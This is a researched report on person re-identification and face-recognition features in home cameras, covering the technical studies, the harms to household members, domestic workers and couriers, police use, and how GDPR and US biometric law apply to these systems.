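|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with no further training | 68.3% | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| CLIP, further trained on objects and people | 88.7% | 34.7% | 26.3% |
| CLIP, further trained on objects only | 86.8% | 33.8% | 23.5% |
| Same design, trained from scratch on objects only | 78.4% | 19.6% | 17.7% |

Leaving people out of the further training made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues call this overlearning, where a network learns to do something it wasn't trained for. To tell one red car from another, a network must detect small differences in colour, pattern and shape, which also helps it tell one red coat from another.

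But CLIP already scored 68.3% on the video clips before any further training, and its original web pictures surely included many people. So the 86.8% score on its own doesn't show that a network can learn to match people without ever having seen one.

The network trained from scratch is better evidence because it had no earlier web training. It still scored 78.4% on the clips, and it also beat the untuned CLIP on Market-1501, though not on CUHK03. Pretraining therefore explains part of CLIP's result, but training on objects is enough to produce much of the same ability.

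These networks perform far worse than specialist re-ID networks such as ReID-R, though a home system has far fewer people to tell apart. They can also match people by their belongings. On CUHK03, a normally trained object-search network scored 25.6% when comparing only upper clothing and 18.5% when comparing only bags. A search for a blue backpack can therefore be used to find the child who carries it, even if the product blocks searches for people.

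*From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, April 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It examined CLIP and three other general-purpose image networks and concluded that they expose little facial identity. It set a strict threshold, at which a system should wrongly match only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people. In the celebrity-photo test with the most training examples, ArcFace, a dedicated face-recognition network, correctly matched 94% of pairs of photos of the same person. CLIP matched 19.8%, and the other three between 5.7% and 9.8%. Attempts to rebuild recognisable faces succeeded 67% to 100% of the time from face-recognition vectors, depending on the method, but hardly ever from the general-purpose ones.

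Both findings can be true, because the two studies tested different things. George and colleagues used close-up portraits, so the networks had to recognise a face across different photos. Nguyen and colleagues used whole figures, usually in the same clothes. George and colleagues also found that the general-purpose networks respond more to the surroundings than to the face, even in a tightly cropped portrait. Such a network could still match a person by their coat, even though it would be bad at recognising their face in a new setting.

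The threshold was strict, at one false match in 10,000. A home system can tolerate a much higher rate, and CLIP would then match more of the true pairs. The researchers work for Persona, a company that sells identity verification. They write that privacy rules create demand for networks that aren't explicitly biometric, so their employer has a commercial interest in the result. They also say that failed attempts to rebuild faces don't prove that a vector is safe.

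How much a system stores also matters. George and colleagues tested one vector per picture, but CLIP also computes a vector for each small square of the picture. According to *TrustCLIP* (2026), an image generator can use these to rebuild the picture in rich detail. A product that keeps the full set could therefore reveal far more than the single vectors in the April study, even though both could be described as "CLIP data, no images".

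## Who is being watched through these features today?

Google, Amazon's Ring and Apple all offer home camera features that recognise individual people by their faces. Google's feature also uses body size and clothing, so it can keep recognising someone who has turned away from the camera.

Such a feature can be a convenience or a means of control, depending largely on who holds the account. Most research on this covers home cameras and connected devices in general, so it is good evidence of who watches whom but weak evidence of how much recognition adds to that monitoring.

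### What the products compare and store

Google calls its feature Familiar Faces. When a Nest camera detects an unfamiliar face, the app asks whether the user knows the person and offers to save them. According to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, the feature also uses "additional signals (body size, clothing color, etc.)" when no face is visible. Google doesn't explain the method, but the result resembles the earlier example in which the software applied Sam's name to a view from behind.

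Google announced the clothing signals in June 2026 for subscribers to its Advanced plan. Schoon's *Google Home finally has a plan to fix Nest Cam ‘Familiar Faces’* quotes the announcement, in which Google also promised to update each library automatically with the "most recent and accurate examples". Schoon uses a Nest camera every day and writes that Familiar Faces hadn't worked very well. Google says the change reduces missed and incorrect identifications, but the announcement gives no error rates. T3's *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense* quotes Google as calling the new signals "non-biometric", a word with legal significance that the help page doesn't use to describe them.

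All the Nest cameras in a home share one face library, which contains snapshots of each saved person. Every household member who uses the app can open the library, except children under 13 (the age varies by country). The app also marks each recognition in the recorded video, so one flatmate can look up when another came in. A lodger who hasn't been added to the app can't see any of this, though the cameras can still recognise them.

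Ring's feature has the same name and is off by default. Once the owner turns it on, the software adds every clearly visible face to a library, before anyone names it. Ring's *Familiar Faces (beta)* describes only face matching. This generally works at up to three or four metres on higher-resolution cameras and about two metres on standard ones. Anyone the software can't identify because of distance, lighting or angle appears in a generic "Person" alert. Only the account owner can manage the library, which holds up to 50 people, but other users see the names in alerts. The app can also filter recordings by person.

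Apple's HomeKit Secure Video also compares faces on camera with faces from earlier footage or, if the user agrees, from their photo library. A hub in the house, such as an Apple TV, analyses the video.

| Service | What it compares | Where it keeps the recognition data |
|---|---|---|
| Google Familiar Faces | Faces, body size and clothing | In the camera for newer Nest models, in the cloud for older Nest models and Walmart's onn cameras |
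| Ring Familiar Faces | Faces | In Ring's cloud |
| Apple HomeKit Secure Video | Faces | In iCloud, with end-to-end encryption |

Apple's *HomeKit camera security* describes end-to-end encryption for both recordings and stored faces. Only the user's own devices hold the keys, so Apple shouldn't be able to view either. Google says it encrypts the face data from older Nest cameras and doesn't access it. Its newer cameras store faces and the clothing and body signals in internal memory, but they still use the cloud for what Google calls "cleanup", so some processing may happen off the device.

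Apple may also have moved closer to re-ID with iOS 27, released in September 2026. When someone walks past one camera and then another, the Home app now groups the two clips as one event, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App*. Plumerai sells this kind of grouping as re-identification. MacRumors doesn't specify whether Apple's software compares people's appearance or only uses the times of the clips.

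### The promised benefits

All three companies promise fewer or more useful alerts. Ring's app can announce "Chris at Front Door", and the owner can turn off alerts for people who come and go all day. Google's *Gemini for Home* criticises older cameras for a "constant stream of low-context alerts" that leave the owner to work out what matters. Apple now combines related notifications, such as those for someone arriving and then unlocking the door.

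These aims are reasonable, but they depend on accurate recognition. Ring warns that misidentification can occur and advises owners who want "maximum security" to keep alerts on for everyone, which means giving up much of the promised reduction in alerts.

Recognition can also help a family check on care. In its May release notes, Google (2026) suggests asking a smart speaker, "When did the nanny come home?" If the user has told the software that the nanny's name is Alice, it may search the camera history for a familiar face tagged as Alice. Some domestic workers interviewed by He and colleagues agreed that cameras could improve the care of children and older people. One had put a camera in a parent's home, pointing away from private areas, and mostly left it on standby until it detected someone. These are opinions about cameras, not measurements of whether anyone received better care.

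### Partners, parents and other people in the home

Abusers have already used connected devices to harm their partners. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on 20 interviews, which gave first-hand and second-hand accounts of abusers using smart thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers to spy on and harass their partners. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) describes surveillance by an intimate partner as the most common form of domestic abuse involving technology. It adds that abusers often have access to shared devices and accounts, so they may not need to break into them.

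Abusers can continue to monitor a home after they move out. In ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims*, a practitioner describes abusers leaving devices on the home network so they could get access later. Such devices can reveal whether anyone is at home, which could put a victim in physical danger.

Stephenson and colleagues published their study before Ring launched Familiar Faces and before Google added clothing signals, so it can't show that abusers use either feature. But an abuser with a face library could filter video for a partner instead of watching all of it to learn when that partner went out. Google also lets users trigger automations when a camera detects a particular person, and one of its examples is "Luke gets out of car". A family might use this to turn on the porch light, but a controlling partner could use it to learn each time Luke comes home.

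Control within families is often less extreme. One participant in a study by He and colleagues said their father had bought the household's cameras and was the only person who could manage, delete or share the recordings. The participant thought this was because the father saw himself as head of the family. He and colleagues found this pattern in many households, where men configured the devices and women appeared more often in the data.

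Some of the evidence about children and tenants is about what people fear. In *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), people discussed invented scenarios in which parents, landlords and residents used smart cameras to watch children, tenants and domestic workers. One renter didn't want landlords to "record everything all the time". These answers show what people would object to, but not how often landlords or parents use cameras this way.

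### Employers and the people who work in their homes

The nanny in Google's example might see the question differently from the parents, because the answer also records her working hours.

Some of the worst harm in He and colleagues' interviews happened to a live-in nanny in an earlier job as a migrant worker. She described cameras in her bedroom and said she now had post-traumatic stress disorder. She also saw a colleague get slapped after their employer caught the colleague on camera using her phone and demanded to check it. When the employer later demanded to check the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once.

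That employer needed only the time to watch, not recognition software. A named profile would also let an employer pull up every clip of one worker months later, when a dispute arose.

Other harms in the study are still fears. Some workers worried that employers would use crying-baby alerts to test how quickly they responded, or check the logs in a dispute about their diligence. Several felt they couldn't refuse a job with intrusive cameras because they might lose their income or visa, or be blacklisted by their agency. Contracts could also use vague terms such as "CCTV" that cover AI features without naming them. Consent given under these conditions doesn't show much about what a worker would freely accept.

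In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) followed the same conflict over time in Jordan. They reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, including 16 with people from the first round. The participants were employers, domestic workers, policymakers, labour lawyers and activists. Jordan passed its Personal Data Protection Law in 2023, between the two rounds.

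In 2022, employers mostly cited safety and trust to justify cameras. By 2025, they more often argued that the law allowed whatever it didn't forbid. "The law does not say we cannot use cameras," one said. The number of devices had also grown. A maid who took part in both rounds remembered when there was "maybe one camera", but now found devices everywhere and didn't know which were recording. Another worker felt watched for how fast she worked and how long she paused. Albayaydh and colleagues call this a compliance paradox, in which a privacy law raises awareness but also gives employers a new argument for monitoring.

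The interviews are good evidence that employers use this argument, but weaker evidence that the law increased monitoring, since devices were spreading anyway and only four domestic workers took part in both rounds. Jordan's sponsorship system gives employers unusual power, because a domestic worker can't resign or leave the country without the employer's written approval. A cleaner in another country may find it easier to quit, though He and colleagues' participants in the UK described some of the same pressure.

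Cameras also have some benefits for workers. One participant in He and colleagues' study worked for a government official with bodyguards and more than 20 cameras, and felt "100% secure" there. Others accepted cameras in hallways, or valued footage as proof of good work. Participants objected most to having no say in where the cameras were, who could watch and what happened to the data. Ring's deletion rules give them little protection. The company deletes unnamed profiles after 30 days without a recognition, and named ones after 180, but a cleaner who comes every week restarts that period each time the camera recognises her. If the owner has named her, her profile could last until six months after she stops working there.

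### Couriers and neighbours

A courier may be at the door for only ten seconds, but one with a regular route returns to the same cameras. Google's help page suggests "mail carrier" as a label for a saved face. A householder who labels a face this way has a record of when that carrier comes, even without knowing their name.

Ring leaves it to customers to obtain consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, asked whether the company would seek consent from anyone other than camera owners. Ring (2025) replied that it expects customers to follow the law and reminds them in the app that they may need consent. Under Ring's current instructions, visitors can withdraw consent at any time, and the owner must then delete the visitor's profile. To use this right, a courier would first have to find out which customers on their route had saved their face.

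Harm to couriers is less well documented than harm to domestic workers. He and colleagues report one case in which a household sent a delivery company footage from its home camera as proof that the company had left a parcel in a cardboard envelope out in heavy rain. This seems a fair use of a camera, and it didn't require recognition. With recognition, though, a householder could gather footage of every delivery by one courier and use it to complain about that courier rather than about a single delivery.

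Ring's short range offers neighbours some accidental protection, since a camera that recognises faces at three metres won't identify many people across the street. Google's use of clothing and body size could weaken this protection because these new signals might work from farther away, though Google doesn't state their range. Some participants in He and colleagues' study had turned their own cameras away from neighbours' property, which suggests that being watched at work made them more careful at home.

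### People who receive care

Care home residents have little control over who enters their rooms, and some can't object to a camera or understand what it does. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) discusses families who put older residents on camera because they fear abuse by staff. It points out that relatives commit most elder abuse, so a camera may give more power to the people who pose the greater risk. The paper bases this argument on earlier literature, not on a study of residents' experiences.

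Yu and colleagues created their diaries of nursing-home residents to support care, and their study reports no misuse. But a provider with an accurate record of where residents go and whom they spend time with could learn which residents complain together, or decide that someone who wanders at night needs a locked door. These are feared harms, inferred from what the technology can do.

### Companies and the police

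Anyone who stores video in a company's cloud also has to trust its employees. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Ring over staff access to customers' home video. Dataconomy (2025) puts the penalty at $5.8 million. A strong password doesn't protect against people inside the company. End-to-end encryption would keep Ring out of the recordings, and Ring offers it, but customers who turn it on can't use Familiar Faces to recognise their visitors.

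EFF also asked whether Ring could identify every camera that had detected a certain person's face if the police compelled it to. Ring answered only "No." If that is right, Ring can't use a face saved at one house to find the same person at another. But Ring keeps all the face libraries in its own cloud, so this limit depends on the system's design, which the company could change. Such a search would be much harder for Apple, because it doesn't hold the encryption keys.

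Police investigating an incident can already use Ring's Community Requests to ask users in a particular area for footage. Users can refuse, according to Police1, but the people in the footage have no say in whether it is shared. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, seven neighbours shared 168 videos. According to Ring's account, quoted in Privacy Guides' *Amazon Cancels Ring Partnership with Flock* (2026), one video revealed a new witness who helped police identify the suspect's vehicle. That is a serious benefit, though the account comes from the company that runs the service.

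In October 2025, Ring announced plans to link Community Requests with Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras and software operate in more than 5,000 US cities, according to Fortune (2026). The companies cancelled the plan in February 2026. Ring (2026) cited the time and resources the plan would have needed, and said no customer videos had been sent to Flock. Community Requests continues through Axon, another police supplier.

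Flock's records give some reason for caution about such links. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. The searches did not involve home cameras, but they show police using a large camera network for matters far less serious than a shooting.

The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* summarises a Washington Post investigation into Project NOLA, a New Orleans nonprofit with 200 face-recognition cameras that residents and businesses had installed on private property. When a camera detected someone on a wanted list, officers got an alert with the location on their phones. A 2022 city ordinance had limited police face recognition to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners to oversee it, but it was written for searches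 that police ran themselves.

Police used the alerts in dozens of arrests from 2023, and supporters say the network contributed to a pronounced drop in crime. The city's chief public defender objected that a private operator isn't bound by the safeguards that apply to the police. Shortly before the Post published its findings, the department said it would suspend the alerts. The network shows that householders' cameras can become part of police surveillance without the police owning them, although it isn't an example of re-ID because it recognised faces, not clothing.

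### Following people without their faces

Veritone, a US video analytics company, sells re-ID for use outside the home. Its product, Track, searches recorded footage for people by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories. It can assemble a timeline of one person's movements across places and cameras. In May 2025, MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* reported that Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. US attorneys at the Department of Justice had been using it in criminal investigations since August 2024.

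Chief executive Ryan Steelberg described the idea behind the product as "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in identifying criminals. He added that the product works when a face is covered or out of view. At the time it couldn't process live video, but Steelberg expected it to within a year.

Veritone defends Track as a way to save time on work the police already do. Jon Gacek, who runs its public-sector business, called it a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool. He had earlier told StateScoop, for *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn't need biometrics or license plates*, about a university police chief who had access to 3,000 cameras but no practical way to monitor them. Steelberg hopes the software will clear innocent people as often as it helps catch guilty ones.

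Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* reports that Veritone also promotes Track as privacy-friendly, advertising tracking without any personally identifiable information. But Gacek told StateScoop that customers looking for suspects in riots "generally know who they are" and are trying to find them in the footage. Those customers use Track to link a known person to a series of places and times, even if the software never processes a name.

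The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, called Track the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen in use at scale in the country. ACLU attorney Nathan Wessler rejects the claim that the software only speeds up existing work. Face recognition needs a clear view of a face, but Track lets police search footage without one, which they previously had no reason to collect. If someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, Wessler considers following that person across many videos "pretty equivalent to face recognition". His colleague Jay Stanley accepts that the software will help solve some crimes, but calls it "potentially authoritarian" because it also makes abuse easier.

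Wessler's example is strongest within a day or a season. Accuracy dropped across days in the CHIRLA tests, so Track probably can't follow most people for years the way a face database could. But following people for one afternoon, while they wear the same coat, is enough for investigators to establish who attended a protest and where they went afterwards.

Leaving out faces doesn't make the matching neutral either. A Veritone spokesperson said the software uses skin tone to tell people apart, though users can't search by skin colour. In its summary, The Marshall Project says the software can't be used to track people by skin colour, which is true of the search options but not the matching.

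MIT Technology Review reports that agencies can add videos to Track that members of the public submit in response to police requests, including recordings from Ring cameras. It doesn't identify a case in which this happened. Steelberg said that several ongoing cases included evidence from Track, but he couldn't name them. Track does its own matching, so the police would need only the video. Home footage could therefore supply a sighting even if the camera had never recognised anyone or its owner had deleted every face and vector.

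## Is an appearance vector biometric data, and whose consent does the law require?

Plumerai and Veritone both promote matching without faces to customers who can't use face recognition. Whether such matching falls outside the rules on biometric data depends on how each statute defines the term. In Europe the definition also largely determines whose permission a camera owner or company needs. They may be able to justify storing the gardener's appearance vector without asking the gardener if it is ordinary personal data, but they will usually need the gardener's explicit consent if it is biometric data used to identify someone.

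Plumerai writes that re-ID "does not rely on privacy-sensitive biometric data such as facial features", because it works from clothing, posture and hairstyle. The best argument for this position is that lawmakers gave biometrics special protection because they are permanent. When Illinois passed its biometric privacy law in 2008, legislators explained that people can change a stolen social security number but not their own biology. A stolen faceprint could identify a gardener for decades, while a vector that mostly reflects green overalls loses its value when the gardener buys a different pair. If the law treated both alike, camera makers would have less reason to choose appearance vectors over faceprints.

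Critics argue that a dated list of someone's arrivals and departures exposes the same routine whether the software built it from a face or a coat. They say people wanted limits on face recognition because it lets a stranger follow one person through many recordings. The ACLU's Nathan Wessler compared Veritone's Track to face recognition for the same reason. The point about overalls is also weaker if the gallery keeps several outfits per person.

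### The European definition

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person. It still covers a record labelled only P-0192, since the owner can usually work out who the Tuesday visitor is. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that re-ID always involves personal data when there are people in the footage. They reject the argument that the law covers only people who are actually identified, citing European regulators who in 2007 treated a whole video surveillance system as handling data about identifiable people. A company that receives only vectors may have a better argument. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A camera company with the customer's name and address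 would find it hard to show that it has no such means.

Biometric data is a narrower category. Under Article 4(14), it is personal data that meets three conditions:

- It results from "specific technical processing".
- It relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
- It allows or confirms the "unique identification" of that person.

Article 9 then prohibits processing such data for the purpose of uniquely identifying someone, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

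An appearance vector easily meets the first condition, since a neural network computes it for the purpose of matching. The second is harder because the vector can reflect clothing, which isn't a characteristic of the wearer, as well as build, gait and posture, which are. Pal and colleagues found that re-ID vectors encode body mass index more strongly than any other trait they tested. A vendor who claimed that its vectors describe only clothing would have to show that they don't also encode the wearer's body.

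Most of the disagreement is about the third condition. Nguyen and colleagues analysed it under the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police use of data and defines biometric data in the same words. They consider re-ID "unlikely" to count as biometric identification. Most re-ID networks learn from low-resolution pictures that often lack distinct biometric features, so they match people by clothes, bags and soft biometrics such as body shape. These cues are neither stable nor unique to one person, and often nobody can tell which of them produced a match. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that if a combination of such cues were enough to meet the condition, any AI search for a person's appearance would be biometric identification, and biometric data would be harder to distinguish from ordinary personal data.

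This argument is strongest for a distant street camera that links sightings of the same person over an afternoon. It is weaker for a front-door camera, whose pictures are larger and often include a face, because Metz and colleagues showed that networks trained to recognise bodies can use faces. A vendor's claim to match only clothes also becomes weaker as its product gets better at recognising people who have changed clothes.

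It is also unclear how large a group someone must be singled out from for it to count as "unique identification". Height and build may well be enough to single someone out in a family of four, though not in a city. Nguyen and colleagues cite legal scholars who look for features that are distinctive and stable over time, which suggests a comparison with people in general. If the test were instead whether a system can single someone out in its actual setting, Article 9 would cover far more home cameras.

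The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has taken a position closer to the critics'. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the Board concludes that Article 9 doesn't apply when a shop adapts advertisements to customers' apparent age and gender, if the system only sorts people into groups. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this example to argue that a couple of soft biometrics aren't enough. But if a shop uses physical characteristics to detect when the same customer comes back or enters another area, the Board regards the purpose as unique identification, so Article 9 applies from the start.

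That nearly describes re-ID, and it doesn't require a name. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, and the Board was writing about physical characteristics, so a system that compared only clothes could still fall outside Article 9. But Plumerai's product also uses posture, so its general statement that re-ID avoids biometric data is doubtful in Europe. The short storage time Plumerai promises would reduce the harm, but the definition of biometric data has no minimum storage time.

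The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar definition of biometric data but omits the condition about unique identification. It defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity by comparison with a database. The Act's preamble lists the face, body shape, gait and posture as examples of such features. A vendor can argue that linking two sightings of an unnamed visitor doesn't establish anyone's identity, and that, under the preamble, "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. This argument is weaker once the owner has entered the visitor's name.

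Classification under the AI Act matters mostly to companies. The Act treats remote biometric identification systems as high-risk and places duties on their suppliers, but it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A homeowner therefore has no duties as a user, whatever features the camera compares.

### What US states protect

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) defines biometric identifiers by a closed list: retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It expressly excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. A vector of someone's clothes and build therefore falls outside the Act, which leaves critics little room to argue that its function makes it biometric. Their best remaining argument would be that a particular "body" network also measures the face when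 one is visible.

Other states use different wording. The table gives the likely position of a vector computed from a person's whole appearance.

| Law | What it protects | A whole-body appearance vector |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | The closed list above | Outside, unless it contains a scan of face geometry |
| Texas, biometric identifier law | Nearly the same closed list | Outside, with the same exception |
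| Virginia, Consumer Data Protection Act | Automatic measurements of biological characteristics used to identify someone, but not video or "data generated therefrom" | Probably outside |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics used "singly or in combination" to establish identity, including gait patterns | Possibly inside for gait and build, outside for clothes |

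California's wording favours the critics most because it allows for combinations of weak traits. But its law regulates businesses above a certain size and mainly gives consumers a right to limit how those businesses use sensitive data, so the businesses generally don't have to ask for consent first. Virginia requires consent for sensitive data but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Its law also excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context, which seems to leave out a courier or nanny at work.

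BIPA covers less technology but is much easier to enforce. A company must tell people in writing what data it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release before collecting it. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the law. Techlicious puts damages at $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, and reports that Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case over photo tagging. Google paid about $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, according to Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), which a law firm filed in a separate case. Payments this large give companies a strong reason to keep face recognition features out of Illinois, and perhaps to develop features that don't rely on faces.

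### Clothes linked to a face library

Google's Familiar Faces combines a face library with body size and clothing colour. The system uses the colour of a jacket to attach a known person's name to a sighting, although this doesn't make the colour itself any more biometric.

Under the GDPR, it would be artificial to judge the clothing match separately from the face match. The face vectors are biometric data, the library exists to identify particular people, and the clothing signals, which Google called "non-biometric", serve the same purpose when no face is visible. Article 9 would therefore very probably cover the whole feature. The same reasoning would apply to a camera maker that used Plumerai's option to combine re-ID with face identification, even if re-ID alone was exempt.

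Illinois law is less clear on this point. BIPA also protects "biometric information", which is any information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify an individual. A plaintiff could argue that the name given to a person seen from behind is based on the earlier face scan. A company could answer that the second match came from a photograph of a jacket, and that the Act excludes information derived from photographs. Google avoids the question by withholding the whole feature in Illinois. *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026), a note by the law firm Baird Holm, describes this as a sign that Google had considered its legal risk under BIPA.

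### When a camera's owner becomes answerable

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". The leading case on home cameras is *Ryneš*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2014 under the GDPR's predecessor. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put a camera on his house after repeated attacks on his family and windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window in 2007, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming.

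The Court held that the exemption doesn't cover a camera that films a public space, even partly. Ryneš was therefore responsible for the recording, although he had no commercial purpose and nobody else could view it. But the Court added that the law could take account of his interest in protecting his property and family. A camera owner outside the exemption can still film lawfully if they have a legal ground and meet the other requirements.

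Many doorbells face a pavement, so their owners are in much the same position as Ryneš. They should tell people about the camera, record no more than they need, and respond when someone asks for a copy of their data or its deletion. The EDPB's video guidelines suggest that people should normally keep recordings for only a few days, and that they need a stronger justification to keep them beyond 72 hours. To recognise someone who visits weekly, a gallery has to keep that person's data for at least a week.

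Google advises Nest owners to avoid recording public paths or a neighbour's property, and to get visitors' consent if they use familiar-face alerts. Following the first recommendation would keep most owners within the *Ryneš* limit, though this is hard with a doorbell on a narrow street. In the UK, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, a county court applied them to a homeowner's Ring doorbell and cameras in *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021). The judge found against him, partly because the devices could pick up conversations well beyond his property.

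The law is less clear indoors. The EDPB gives the example of a fenced garden that only the owner and their family regularly enter, and considers a camera there exempt if it doesn't film beyond the fence. That example doesn't cover a garden where a gardener also works every Tuesday. It is also hard to call a camera's use purely personal when it records a nanny at work, because the parents are using it as employers.

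Under the GDPR's preamble, the household exemption doesn't cover manufacturers or other companies that provide the means for household processing. A company that keeps the face library in its own cloud needs a legal basis for its part in the processing, even when the customer doesn't. Ring told the EFF that it expects customers to follow the law, but this doesn't explain what Ring's own legal basis would be.

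### Whose consent, and can they refuse?

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. It is only one of six legal grounds for using ordinary personal data. For a home camera, the most likely alternative is legitimate interests, which applies when the data is necessary for a genuine purpose and using it doesn't unfairly override the rights of the person recorded. Grouping a courier's sightings for ten minutes to prevent repeated alerts might pass this test without the courier's consent.

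Legitimate interests alone can't justify processing under Article 9, which requires explicit consent or another of its exceptions. The dispute over clothing therefore matters in practice. If the ten-minute grouping counts as biometric identification, it needs the courier's explicit consent or another exception, however briefly the vectors are kept.

A co-resident is the easiest person to ask for consent, and flatmates on equal terms could reasonably agree to a shared camera. That agreement means little if one of them can't turn the feature off or delete their own profile. It means even less if the account holder is a controlling partner who could punish a refusal. The household exemption may free that partner from any GDPR duties for a camera inside the home. The co-resident would then have to rely on other law, such as harassment or stalking laws, which deal with conduct after it has caused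 harm.

A parent usually decides for a child. The GDPR lets children consent for themselves to online services offered directly to them from an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. A camera on the landing isn't such a service, so whether a child can consent to it depends more on national rules and the child's own understanding. A parent's permission doesn't cover a visiting school friend. If a company or owner relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, the GDPR requires them to give particular weight to the person being a child.

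Google's age restrictions for home members under 13 only limit what children can do with the feature and don't stop the camera from recognising them. Younger members can still see familiar-face events in the app.

Consent is harder still for someone with dementia, who may understand the camera in the morning and not in the evening. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to start by presuming that a person has capacity, and to assess it separately for each decision. If the person can't decide even with help, others must act in their best interests. A daughter or husband doesn't automatically have a general power to consent for them, but someone with the right power of attorney, or a court-appointed deputy, may be able to decide.

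Article 9 of the GDPR also allows a care provider to process biometric data without consent when this is necessary for health or social care under professional secrecy, or to protect vital interests when a person can't consent. The care exception could cover fall monitoring for a resident who no longer understands it. But the provider can keep only what is necessary, and a system rarely needs to recognise a resident who lives alone. Neither exception obviously covers a visiting friend whom the camera also recognises.

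Employees often can't safely refuse consent. Because of this imbalance of power, the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent advise employers not to rely on it for most data processing at work. This fits what UK domestic workers told He and colleagues about refusing jobs with cameras. An employer would usually have to rely on legitimate interests for an ordinary camera, and on a specific provision of employment law for biometric data. Convenience in checking a nanny's hours is unlikely to justify using biometric data, since a written timesheet would do.

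Illinois takes almost the opposite approach. Under BIPA, a written release can be one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so a cleaner there could lawfully have to choose between signing and losing her job. The release gives her notice and a document to rely on later, but European regulators would be unlikely to consider it free consent.

The courier's problem is the opposite of the employee's, because nobody has a practical chance to ask for consent. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) quotes Amazon's statement that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in ten used recognition, a driver would have to read and answer at least 15 consent requests a shift. According to US senator Ed Markey's office, drivers who want their face data deleted might have to contact hundreds or thousands of homes separately.

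A sign by the gate can tell the courier about the camera, but the EDPB's video guidelines explain that walking into a marked area doesn't normally count as the clear affirmative act that consent requires. The courier also has to enter the area to do the job.

Getting consent only from the people saved in the library isn't enough either, because the system has to analyse every visitor's face to check whether it matches a saved one. The EDPB discusses a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the Board considers the system unlawful unless all the other guests whose faces it scans have agreed too. A familiar-face doorbell works the same way, so a courier is in the same position as an ordinary hotel guest. Ring recommends that owners tell the people they save, according to SmarterArticles, but this leaves out everyone else the camera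 scans.

### The 2026 lawsuits

In 2026, people who had never bought the cameras raised these questions in US courts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted an earlier BIPA case in which people without Ring doorbells accused the company of collecting their facial images. A federal court allowed that case to proceed.

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington state on 1 June 2026. In *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), he alleges that the Familiar Faces feature collected his facial data without consent when he visited friends and relatives. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face the feature has processed, with a separate group for Virginia. He also alleges that Ring has no established policy on collecting the faces of minors who pass its cameras.

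Sigwalt can't use BIPA, so he relies on laws written mostly for other purposes. His claims include unfair business practices, use of a person's likeness for trade without written consent, computer invasion of privacy, intrusion upon seclusion (an unreasonable intrusion into someone's private affairs) and negligence. Some fit awkwardly, such as the likeness claim, because the statute concerns a person's "name, portrait, or picture" and Ring compares numerical templates inside a customer's account. Intrusion upon seclusion seems closer to his complaint, but a court would have to decide how much privacy a guest can expect on a friend's porch.

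Sigwalt also argues that Ring's templates are biometric data under Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act. The Act excludes data generated from video recordings, which is an obvious difficulty because a camera computes faceprints from video. Another difficulty is that the attorney general enforces the Act, which may be why Sigwalt makes the argument through a general consumer protection claim.

*Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) summarises two of the companies' arguments for dismissing the case: the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their own faces, and they can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers didn't authorise. Sigwalt's complaint is open to the first argument because it names no particular camera or date, but a bystander has no ordinary way to find out whether Ring processed their face.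 SmarterArticles reports that plaintiffs in one of the Google cases make the same point, writing that Google designed its system to make such information "virtually impossible" for them to obtain. If courts demand proof of processing at the outset, the secrecy that people are complaining about could prevent them from suing over it.

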